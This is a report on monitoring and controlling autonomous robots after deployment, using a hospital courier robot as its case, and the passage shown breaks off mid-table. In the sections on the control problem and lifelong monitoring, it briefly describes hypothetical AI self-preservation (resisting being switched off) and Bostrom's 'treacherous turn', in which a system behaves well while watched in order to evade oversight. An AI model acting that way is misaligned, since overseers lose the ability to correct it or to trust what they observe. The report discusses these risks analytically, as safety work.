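# Monitoring and controlling autonomous robots after deployment

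## What the control problem is and why robots are monitored after deployment

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves without continuous human direction. Examples include driverless cars, pavement delivery robots, hospital couriers and humanoids. Manufacturers test these robots before deployment, and in some fields a regulator must approve them. The robots then work for years, during which their software and surroundings change and people find new jobs for them. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about how a robot behaves in real use. People do it because of the control problem, which is the problem of keeping an autonomous system acting within human intentions, and correctable when it does not.

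Moxi is a fair example of a deployed robot. It carries medicines, lab samples and supplies between hospital departments, and can open doors with its arm. Wessling (2026) reported in *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics* that the fleet had about 100 robots in more than 25 American hospitals and had completed over 1.25 million tasks.

At the design stage, engineers at Moxi's manufacturer, Diligent Robotics, can see and change almost everything, though the first Moxi's mobile base comes from another company, Fetch Robotics. Once the robot is on a ward, more people can see it but fewer can change it. Nurses pass it all day. The hospital, as operator, decides what it carries and how many robots to keep (Children's Hospital Los Angeles went from two to three), but the manufacturer still controls the software. Patients and visitors share the corridor with the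 robot but have no say in what it does.

The robot itself also changes after deployment. *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), in the trade publication The Robot Report, describes a second version that Diligent began rolling out in August 2026. The robots record what happens in working hospitals, and the company uses those recordings to train a new version of their world model in the cloud, then sends the improvements back as software updates. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first generation often had to move conservatively and that the new one can move with more confidence without giving up safety. She may well be right, but staff who learned to walk around the first version now share corridors with a robot that moves less cautiously.

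The companies behind the robot also changed. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots on city pavements, agreed in January 2026 to buy Diligent for $29 million. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, has since announced in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that the purchase is complete. Zebra Technologies, the owner of Fetch, wound down its mobile robot business, and Skild AI bought Zebra's robotics division. According to The Robot Report, Fetch's customers, including Diligent, were left in an uncertain position. Diligent designed Moxi 2.0 so that it can keep the Fetch base or switch to another.

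Retirement is the last stage of a robot's life. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the life cycle of such systems from research and design to decommissioning, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) includes repair and end-of-life recycling in its definition of responsible robotics. If a hospital switches off a robot and puts it in storage, any maps and recordings the robot sent to a company's servers will stay there until the company deletes them.

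This report refers to five parties. The manufacturer makes the robot and its software, and the operator runs it in a particular place. Some robots also have a remote supervisor, who receives alerts and can give limited orders. A regulator sets legal conditions and may be able to force a correction. A bystander is near the robot but does not use it and has not agreed to its presence. The party that can best see a problem often cannot fix it, so much of monitoring consists of getting information from that party to one that can.

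### Three problems under one name

Writers on artificial intelligence, safety engineers and scholars of technology policy all worry about control, and they mean different things by it.

The best-known version of the control problem concerns AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019). They ask whether people can keep a highly capable system within their intentions, and correct it if they specified those intentions badly. This gets harder as systems become more capable. A machine can't reach any goal once it is switched off, so a system that plans well enough will tend to choose actions that keep it running, even though nobody designed it to preserve itself. Bostrom sorts the remedies into limits on what a system can do and ways of shaping its goals. Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain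 about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has made a mistake. Today's hospital courier robots plan routes without reasoning about their supervisors, so they are not the kind of system either writer had in mind.

The engineering version of the control problem applies even to machines that aren't intelligent. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduced a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures and try to break the chain by making parts more reliable or adding spares. STAMP treats an accident as inadequate enforcement of constraints, which are rules about what must always or never happen.

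Her example is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water stayed at a trickle, the reactor overheated, and its contents were released into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint linking the flow of water to the addition of catalyst. A robot could have the same flaw. For example, a courier robot designed to stop on any fault could stop in the doorway of an operating theatre.

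To control anything, on this account, a controller needs four things, which Leveson takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby:

1. a goal, such as never pressing against a person;
2. a means of affecting the system, such as brakes;
3. a model of the system, including how it can change;
4. a way to find out what state the system is in now.

Accidents often happen when a robot's model of the world does not match the facts. Yang and colleagues cite a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull the taxi over. Pulling over is often sensible, but in this case the taxi should have stayed still.

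The same four requirements apply to people and organisations. A manufacturer controls a fleet, and a regulator controls manufacturers. In Leveson's scheme, constraints pass down this hierarchy and feedback passes up. The manufacturer must tell operators what it assumed about the place where the machine would work, and operators must report how it performs there. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), a restatement of the theory, defines risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas older methods multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. Under Leveson's definition, a robot can become riskier because nobody reads the reports any more, even if none of its parts wear out.

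The policy version of the control problem concerns whole technologies. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described it as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young and society could still steer it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge arrives late because effects become evident only as a technology spreads and embeds itself in social and economic life. Being embedded also makes the technology hard to remove. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, for example, credits its Moxi robots with more than 40,000 deliveries and over 16,000 hours of carrying that its staff did not have to do. A hospital that is unhappy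 with two robots on trial can send them back, but a hospital that removes robots after they have taken on that much work has to find people to do it.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He favoured technologies in which mistakes show up quickly and have a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying the remedy, and he wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched. Diligent's replaceable base is a decision about control cost. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never says how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would gain influence over decisions, which is a problem for bystanders. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that the dilemma is a real one. That view has some merit for robots. Collingridge studied nuclear power and large irrigation schemes, which nobody can alter overnight, whereas one software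 update can alter a whole fleet of robots, although dependence on them is still slow to change.

### The case for lifelong monitoring

The argument for watching robots throughout their working lives has four premises:

1. Tests before deployment cannot reveal every hazard.
2. Robots and their settings change after the tests.
3. When control starts to slip, it leaves signs that someone can observe.
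4. Somebody able and obliged to act sees those signs in time.

If all four hold, monitoring will prevent harm that testing alone would not. Missed hazards and later changes show only that testing is not enough. Whether monitoring can prevent the remaining harm depends on the signs and the response, and the argument is weaker on those two points.

Tests clearly miss hazards. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where, before opening, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, the process industry's standard hazard study, in which experts work through the ways each part of a process might deviate from what its designers intended. The team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement concerning a gas supply valve, and that omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running. A robot in a hospital corridor works in a much less orderly setting, so its hazards are probably harder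 to foresee. Very rare harms may also never occur during a test programme of any practical length.

The limits of testing do not show that monitoring is the right response, and a manufacturer who plans to catch problems in the field has skipped two other options. One is to design safety in from the start, which Leveson recommends because changes to a finished system are expensive and tend to introduce new problems. The other is to keep the robot out of the setting entirely, which is the sensible choice if a hazard there would be intolerable even once.

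Changes in robots after testing are just as well documented. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) points out that the usual verification methods assume a system whose behaviour stays the same, so when a system learns, the earlier verification probably no longer applies. How much this matters depends on where the learning happens. If a hundred robots each learned on their own ward, they would soon all behave differently, and none would have been tested in its current form. When a company trains one model centrally and sends it out as an update, as Diligent does, it can test each version first.

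Robots' uses also change after deployment. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and civil aviation, met in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) lists the repurposing of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits among the difficulties. Moxi may undergo a similar change. Kashani told Wessling that some hospitals would find it valuable for the robot to go outside, where there are kerbs and rain.

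A robot's surroundings can change without anyone making a major decision. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands while operators were warming it up with liquid ethylbenzene. According to Leveson, scientists had originally shown that the reactor's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. Everyone involved still believed a runaway reaction was impossible. Freezing a robot's software would not protect it from such changes, because the ward where it works would still get new doors and new staff.

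Such changes often leave signs. The altered catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier space shuttle flights before the loss of Challenger, and a leak much like the one that devastated Bhopal in 1984 had happened there the year before. But investigators found these warnings by working back from disasters, so these cases don't show how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster, or how many disasters had no warning.

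The premise fails for sudden and rare harms. If a robot will tip over only when the floor is wet, the load is heavy and a child runs out, all at once, thousands of uneventful deliveries will give no hint of the danger. Counting minor problems does not reliably help either. The process industry has long treated leaks as a warning sign, but Leveson says they would not have revealed the rising risk in the major accidents of recent decades. She proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the design and raising the alarm when one stops being true. At Moerdijk, that would have meant checking the composition of the catalyst. For a hospital robot, it might mean checking floor surfaces or how many people use a corridor at night. This method covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down.

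The premise also fails for a system that behaves differently when watched. Bostrom calls the extreme case the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak, because cooperation serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough. More observation of its good behaviour would then be falsely reassuring. A similar problem can arise without any scheming. If engineers review a robot only on the days they visit, and staff clear the corridors for visitors, the records will only show how the robot works in clear corridors. Unannounced checks and continuous recording address this second problem fairly well, but they do much less against a system that can work out when it is being watched, or that assumes it always is and waits.

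Even a clear sign is useless if it reaches the wrong person or arrives late. As a matter of arithmetic, monitoring prevents a harm only when

time to detect + time to decide + time for the action to take effect < time until the harm.

Leveson lists the delays in any control loop: sensors sample at intervals, actuators respond late to commands, and the process itself takes time to react. If a remote supervisor takes five seconds to read an alert, a robot moving at one metre per second travels five metres in that time, however diligent the supervisor is.

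The response failed in other ways at Moerdijk. The operators saw alarms but thought they were normal during start-up. They had a duty to act, but the display did not show them how fast the temperature was rising. Dutch inspectors, short of resources, mostly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks. At the end, the relief devices worked as designed but lacked the capacity to relieve pressure that was rising so fast.

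*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports a distinction between control, which combines observation with the capacity to act directly, and oversight, which is indirect observation that may or may not lead to an intervention. A manufacturer that reads its fleet's logs every month has oversight. In the second before a collision, only control can help, and it has to be on the robot. Regulators seem aware of this gap. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the evidence the bodies at the Manchester workshop wanted to see included guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed.

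The usual reply to these objections is that monitoring is one of several layers of protection, and nobody proposes to rely on it alone. Diligent says that all of Moxi's safety behaviours run on board, so the robot can avoid people without a network connection or anyone watching. The reply is sound but incomplete, because layers can interfere with one another. At Moerdijk, one protection shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure climbed further. Layers also decay, usually because someone is saving money. The Bhopal plant had many layers, but by the night of the disaster its owners had turned off the refrigeration and put off maintenance. A manufacturer that relies on this reply therefore has to monitor the other layers as well as the robot.

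Monitoring helps most with the engineering version of the control problem. It supplies the fourth item on Ashby's list, knowledge of the system's present state, and it can show when the controller's model is out of date. It addresses perhaps half of Collingridge's dilemma, since it reveals harm earlier but does nothing by itself to make a hospital less dependent on its robots. It helps least with the AI version, where the worry is that a system will be capable enough to anticipate its monitors.

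### The monitoring loop

Whoever does the monitoring, the work has the same five steps:

set a limit → observe → compare → act → check that the action worked → back to the limit

Operators should set a limit before they collect observations, which are of little use without one. A hospital may know that its robots brake hard nine times a day, but it can't tell whether that is too often until someone decides what the limit is. It should compare each month's figure with that limit rather than with the previous month's, because a slow decline changes the figure too little from month to month to be noticed.

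People tend to skip the final step of checking that a command was carried out. In several accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators ordered a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. Leveson explains that the wiring detected only whether power had reached the valve, not the valve's position. Fleet software can mislead operators in the same way. An "update sent" message confirms only that the server sent the update, and a robot parked in a basement with no signal may still be running last month's version.

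Several of these loops run at once, at very different speeds. The examples below are for a hospital robot, and the times are rough.

| Who runs the loop | Limit | What they observe | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor on the robot | Minimum distance from a person | Readings from the robot's sensors | Brake | Fractions of a second |
| Remote supervisor | Longest time the robot may block a corridor | An alert and a camera view | Order it to wait elsewhere | Seconds to minutes |
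| Operator | Wards and hours open to the robot | Staff complaints, near misses | Change the routes or withdraw the robot | Hours to days |
| Manufacturer | Highest acceptable rate of hard braking | Records from the whole fleet | Correct the software | Days to months |
| Regulator | Legal safety requirements | Accident reports, inspections | Order a recall or change the rules | Months to years |

Leveson notes that a common way to cope with delay is to delegate control to whoever is closest to the process. This is why braking should be controlled on the robot. But fast control loops like this one respond to each event separately, so they can miss patterns. A robot that brakes for a phantom obstacle twenty times a day responds correctly each time, and only someone comparing it with the rest of the fleet will suspect a faulty sensor. Slower loops can detect such patterns, and their main output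 is better limits for the fast loops.

The table has no row for bystanders. A visitor who has just jumped out of a robot's way has evidence that may not appear in any log, and that evidence enters a loop only if the visitor has someone to tell.

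## Setting limits and responsibilities through responsible innovation

Before a robot starts work, somebody has to decide what it may do, what counts as going wrong, who will monitor it and who can stop it. A hospital that puts off these decisions until the first accident will make them in a hurry, when staff are worried about blame and the wards already rely on the robot.

Even stopping a robot takes some planning. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, point out that a robot still affects the space around it after someone turns it off. If a nurse stops a courier robot in front of a fire door, it will block the door until someone moves it, so the hospital also has to name a person who can move it.

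### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

In responsible innovation, the people developing a technology and others it may affect consider its purposes and effects together, while it can still be changed. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) gave the approach four dimensions in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They developed the framework partly through a British geoengineering project called SPICE. Researchers on the project wanted to pump water up a kilometre-long hose held aloft by a balloon, as a step towards spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. The funders made the test conditional on a review, and the review panel asked for more work on public views and possible future uses. The funders postponed the test, and in 2012 the researchers cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over a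 patent application.

Stilgoe and colleagues were writing about research, but each dimension also calls for a decision about a deployed robot:

- Anticipation means asking what might happen, including what nobody intends. The hospital and the manufacturer must decide which events will count as going wrong, and write them down before there is an incident to argue over.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own aims and assumptions. A manufacturer that measures success in completed deliveries will count a delivery as a success even if patients had to press themselves against the wall. It must decide who else will check its assumptions.
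- Inclusion means giving people outside the project a say. The decision is who helps to set the limits and whose complaints can trigger action. A hospital can at least ask its patients and staff, which is harder to arrange for a robot on a public pavement.
- Responsiveness means being able to change course. Somebody must have the authority to restrict or withdraw the robot, and the contract must not penalise the hospital for doing so.

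Responsiveness probably matters most after deployment. A hospital that can't change anything gains little from foreseeing problems or consulting patients.

### From principles to rules

Winfield and Jirotka place responsible innovation within a roadmap in which ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation. For example, the principle that care robots must be safe underlies ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots. A regulator can then refuse to license a robot until its manufacturer shows that the robot complies with such a standard. Winfield and Jirotka admit that this sequence is a simplification. By their count, ten sets of principles for robots and AI had appeared by December 2017, starting with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, with seven of them in 2017 alone. They thought the field had plenty of principles but lacked the standards and regulation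 that should follow.

They propose five "pillars" for companies that want to show they govern themselves ethically:

1. Publish a code of conduct, and give employees a way to raise concerns in confidence.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation, since appointing an ethics manager is not enough.
3. Practise responsible innovation, which includes assessing the ethical risks of every new product and acting on the findings.
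4. Be open about how the governance works, for example by publishing the membership of any ethics board.
5. Really value ethical governance, so that it does not become a smokescreen for profit.

An outsider can check whether a company has a code or publishes its board's membership, but Winfield and Jirotka concede that sincerity is hard to prove. For monitoring, the confidential channel may be the most useful item on the list, because an engineer may learn of a fault long before a customer does. Winfield and Jirotka also want robots to carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

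### Assessing ethical risk

For the risk assessment, Winfield and Jirotka recommend BS 8611, a voluntary British standard from 2016 that was probably the first in the world to deal explicitly with the ethics of robots. *RoboTed* (2020) quotes its two main definitions. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2016 edition covers 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction and unemployment. For each one, the standard gives advice on reducing the risk and checking that the reduction worked.

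The method is much like an ordinary safety assessment, but it counts more things as harm. StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices* explains in a summary of the standard that most physical hazards also bring psychological ones, because people feel fear and stress. A robot that reliably passes 20 centimetres from a bed without touching anyone might satisfy a safety engineer but still need a different route, because it can terrify a patient with dementia.

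The British Standards Institution (BSI) replaced the 2016 edition of BS 8611 in 2023. According to *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the new edition covers a robot's whole life cycle and is meant for managers and operators as well as designers. In its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI warned that the suggested remedies may not be enough in every situation and that users may need to reconsider them. A hospital that moves a robot from the pharmacy corridor to a children's ward should therefore assess it again.

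### Meaningful human control

Even when a robot's hazards have been listed, it may be unclear whether anyone is in control of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that humans must remain in control of decisions to use force, and responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, and suggested applying them to civilian machines too. They argue that having a human "in the loop" does not ensure meaningful control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have too little information, or too few options, to control anything.

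The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a hospital robot that met only standing people in its trials could pass them by learning to stop for upright shapes, and then might not stop for a patient who has fallen. Testers can look for this flaw by changing only the fact that matters.

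How responsive a robot should be depends on its setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a commercial setting. They add that people can change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes. Similarly, a hospital could send its robot along staff corridors, where it would rarely meet a frightened patient.

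The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a robot's engineers know that it can't detect glass doors but assume that the hospital will deal with the problem. The ward manager accepts responsibility for the robot but has never heard of the limitation. The condition fails, even though the hospital's paperwork names a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. Their remedies include training, and they argue that designers have a duty to let users check what a system can do before relying on it.

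A robot can meet both conditions and still behave badly. If it hurries past patients because a manager wants to save money, it is tracking a human reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and leave open whose reasons count in a given place. On a ward at night, a nurse may want a quick delivery while a patient wants quiet, and somebody has to decide which should take priority.

### Feeding experience back into the rules

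Winfield and Jirotka's roadmap runs from principles to rules. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance*, add a route back, from the people who build robots to the people who write the rules. Their project, LIAISON, builds on the COVR Toolkit, an EU-funded website that helps developers find the safety rules for robots working close to people. The process is a loop:

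developers use the toolkit → they report gaps and confusing rules → researchers collect the reports → regulators and standards bodies revise the rules → the toolkit displays the new rules → back to the developers

The team tested the reporting stage with surveys and workshops on care, rehabilitation and farm robots. Among 26 respondents to one question, 40% did not know whether their robot was a medical device, which affects the laws it must comply with. Of 27 people asked about the link between robot development and rule-making, 28% saw none and 59% said the link existed but was too complex. The team recruited respondents through robotics networks and social media, so these figures show that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

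The loop seems weakest where it depends on the rule-makers. The group revising ISO 13482 had said it would take account of children, older people and pregnant women, but Drukarch and colleagues found no such change in the 2020 revision. The reports also came mostly from developers. A nurse who sees a patient recoil from a robot has no obvious way to report it through this loop, although Drukarch and colleagues want user groups to help write standards.

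Araiza-Illan and colleagues' roadmap came out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It divides a robot's life into five phases: design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, updates, operation, and maintenance. In every phase, people should be able to trace decisions and changes to whoever made them. Before deployment, an independent organisation should inspect the robot, test it in normal and abnormal conditions, and review its software and risk assessment. Someone should also be accountable for every later change, including changes to software that runs remotely. A hospital with Moxi robots could then find out who approved last month's update and what it changed.

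The roadmap also contains a useful lesson about choosing limits. Imagine two systems that tell a robot where it is. One is right 99% of the time but never notices its mistakes. The other is right only 90% of the time but notices 99% of its mistakes. The share of the time that each robot is lost without knowing it is:

first system: 1%

second system: 10% × 1% = 0.1%

A hospital that set a limit only on accuracy would buy the first system, which leaves the robot lost without detecting it ten times as often as the second. The second system's drawback is that the robot would be lost and detect it about a tenth of the time, and the hospital would need to decide what the robot should do then.

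Araiza-Illan and colleagues identify gaps in the field. The more urgent ones include indicators of progress in responsible robotics, which they expect researchers and standards committees to supply in the short term, and a system for reporting irresponsible incidents and practices, which they expect to take longer and to need legislation. They acknowledge that their roadmap leaves out legal questions and mostly reflects the views of researchers in rich Western countries.

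### A plan for a hospital delivery robot

None of these frameworks includes a finished monitoring plan. The table below sketches one for an imaginary courier robot. The thresholds are illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own.

| Concern | Observable sign | Threshold | Person who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | The robot touches a person | One contact | Nearest member of staff | Press the stop button; keep the robot out of service until the manufacturer explains the contact |
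| Blocked emergency route | The robot stands still in a doorway or bed route | 30 seconds | Remote supervisor | Send it to a waiting bay, or call a porter to push it there |
| Patients' distress | A patient cries out, backs away or asks staff to keep the robot away | One severe reaction, or three milder ones on a ward in a week | Nurse in charge | Keep the robot off the ward; review its route and hours with patients before it returns |
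| Late medicines | Arrival time compared with the promised time | One urgent medicine 15 minutes late, or 2% of all deliveries late in a month | Pharmacy manager | Send urgent medicines by hand until the cause is clear |
| Surveillance of staff | A manager asks for the robot's video or location records | Any request unrelated to safety | Data protection officer | Refuse the request and tell staff representatives |
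| Changed behaviour | An update alters the robot's speed, distance from people or routes | Any such update | Hospital's robot coordinator | Try it on one robot in a quiet area first |

The surveillance row comes from Araiza-Illan and colleagues' observation that workers in factories and warehouses may be more wary of their own managers seeing tracking data than of the robot's supplier seeing it.

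One contact with a person is enough to stop the robot, because nobody should wait for a pattern of injuries. For ordinary deliveries, the plan uses the rate of late deliveries, because human porters are sometimes late too. The hospital should measure the porters' rate before the robot arrives so that it can compare the two.

Distress is the hardest concern to monitor because the robot may not record it. A patient who lies still while a robot passes the bed at night may be frightened, and staff won't know unless they ask. If reporting takes a nurse ten minutes, nurses will report less often, even though the distress continues. The hospital could ask a few patients about distress every week, whether or not anyone has complained.

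It should also count how often the robot passes, because the manufacturer needs the rate of reports per pass to judge whether the robot's design is frightening. Three reports from 30 passes is one in ten, while three from 600 is one in 200. But the nurse in charge should act on the number of reports, since three patients were upset either way.

The plan gives this decision to the nurse because the nurse is there at three in the morning. To meet the tracing condition, the hospital must teach nurses what the robot can and can't do. Nurses must also be able to stop the robot without asking the manufacturer first.

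### Do the frameworks make a difference?

A sceptical hospital manager could fairly complain that all this guidance is voluntary, vague and mostly about the time before the robot arrives.

Winfield and Jirotka point out that buyers can make a voluntary standard binding, and that a government can spread one through a whole supply chain without passing a law by requiring compliance in its procurement contracts. A hospital could likewise write its monitoring plan into the purchase contract, along with the right to suspend the robot. This works for buyers with some bargaining power, but a small clinic may have to accept the manufacturer's terms, and bystanders have no contract.

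Vagueness is harder to fix because the standards themselves can be vague. ISO 13482 requires designers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not cause an "unacceptable risk of harm", but Drukarch and colleagues criticize it for giving no criteria for deciding what is acceptable. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since one limit on distress would hardly suit both a dementia ward and a loading bay. But a contract that repeats the standard's wording will be just as vague, so someone at the hospital has to set numerical limits.

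The complaint about timing is partly out of date because BS 8611 now covers the whole life cycle. But the advice still focuses on the period before deployment. Araiza-Illan and colleagues describe seven verification procedures for that period and give only a few sentences to accountability during operation and maintenance.

There is very little evidence that the frameworks have changed robots in service. In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka found little evidence that ethical principles had been put into practice. In *RoboTed*, an ethical risk assessment led to design changes, but the robot, a teddy bear, was hypothetical. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts the process industry's hazard study to ethical hazards and reports a trial on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. The five participants were the paper's own authors, two of them joining online, so the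 trial can't show what patients or nurses would have noticed. The SPICE review affected a real decision, but that decision concerned a balloon and a hose rather than a robot, and the planned test never took place.

None of these works reports that anyone altered, restricted or withdrew a deployed robot because of one of the frameworks. This may have happened privately, since voluntary assessments need not be public. A hospital could provide better evidence fairly easily by publishing its thresholds before the robot arrives, and later publishing the dates on which the robot crossed them and what the hospital did each time.

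## Choosing technical standards and knowing what they leave out

A hospital with a monitoring plan still has to decide which technical standards its robots should meet. The supplier may list many, but some may apply only to other kinds of robot, or only in areas closed to the public.

A technical standard sets out requirements, methods, guidelines or definitions for repeated use. Experts draft it by consensus, and a recognised body approves it. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, explain that a product or company can typically conform to a specification, a test method or a procedure. Guidelines and definitions are looser. BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics, consists of guidelines, so a supplier who claims to "meet BS 8611" has said very little, and the hospital should ask to see the ethical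 risk assessment.

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing machines, and it needs no formal approval. For example, the American measurement institute NIST publishes designs for wooden obstacle courses that any laboratory can build cheaply. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

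Certificates can cover less than they seem to. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 arm, which moves at up to 10 metres per second without a fence, to ISO 10218-1. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the current edition of that standard, treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so a factory that fits a blade to the arm needs to assess the combination under Part 2. Mantis also hopes its technology will be used in homes, where ISO 10218-1 does not apply.

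### Who writes standards and what gives them force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the main robot safety standards. Its members are national bodies such as BSI in Britain. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical products and writes AI standards jointly with ISO. IEEE, an engineers' association, and UL, an American safety organisation, publish their own standards.

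At ISO, national bodies send experts to a working group, and the document then moves through several stages:

proposal → working draft → committee draft → draft for comment and national votes → final draft → publication

A manufacturer can design a robot to follow a draft standard, but the requirements may change before publication. ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that need power to stay upright, is still in development. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The project won approval in May 2025, and the standard should be published around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, called that fast for a standard.

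Franklin also said that standards are not law, but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. In Europe, standards can also gain legal weight through harmonisation. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Manufacturers that don't follow the standard have to prove compliance another way. The European draft of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is linked to EU machinery law, but following it won't create this presumption until the EU cites it.

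A hospital that makes a standard binding through its purchase contract should name the part and edition it wants and add its own terms, because a standard does not contain all the terms a contract needs. BSI warns of this in its foreword to *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) and adds that users are responsible for applying the standard correctly.

Insurers can make compliance with a standard a condition of cover. After an accident, people can also use standards to help decide who was careless. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, expect lawyers and people settling insurance claims to ask whether the manufacturer had a certified quality management system or had assessed ethical risks. A court may take a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would do, so following it usually helps the manufacturer's defence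 but doesn't settle the case.

A robot that meets a technical standard can face different scrutiny depending on where it is used. A British care home is a workplace, so the Health and Safety Executive can investigate an accident there. Winfield and Studley found no agency responsible for investigating robot accidents in private homes. They write that robots there face no regulatory oversight, which is a little too strong, since product safety law limits what manufacturers may sell.

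### A procedure for choosing

Four questions narrow the list:

1. **What type of robot is it?** For an industrial arm, start with ISO 10218-1, and with ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) for the complete installation. If the robot would fall over without power, look at ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1. For a driverless car, start with UL 4600.
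2. **Where will it work?** ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1 are for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Elsewhere, consider the current ISO 13482, from ISO (2014), and its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. For homes there is also a draft IEC standard, BSI's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026).
3. **Who will be near it?** Trained workers can learn to keep their distance, but toddlers and patients with dementia can't be relied on to do so. A standard written for workers needs a new risk assessment before anyone applies its limits to other people.
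4. **Does the software change?** If it is fixed, the original tests stay relevant for longer. If the manufacturer sends updates, ask who repeats the tests. If the robot learns while working, ask how anyone will notice that its behaviour has changed.

Some standards cover a property that any autonomous system might have, so they are the most likely to remain useful when a robot changes jobs. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers controllability. IEEE 7009, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), covers fail-safe design. Its planned scope included grading how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, which would help a buyer compare two robots.

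It helps to read a standard's exclusions first, because publishers usually put the scope online for free and a buyer can often rule a standard out before paying for it. For example, ISO 10218-1 excludes healthcare robots, which rules it out for Moxi, the hospital courier robot. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but Moxi carries samples and medicines and doesn't care for people directly. The revision is a better fit because it covers service robots in commercial use.

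| Standard | Scope | Status | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots, before installation | Published February 2025 | Manufacturer supplies information for safe use |
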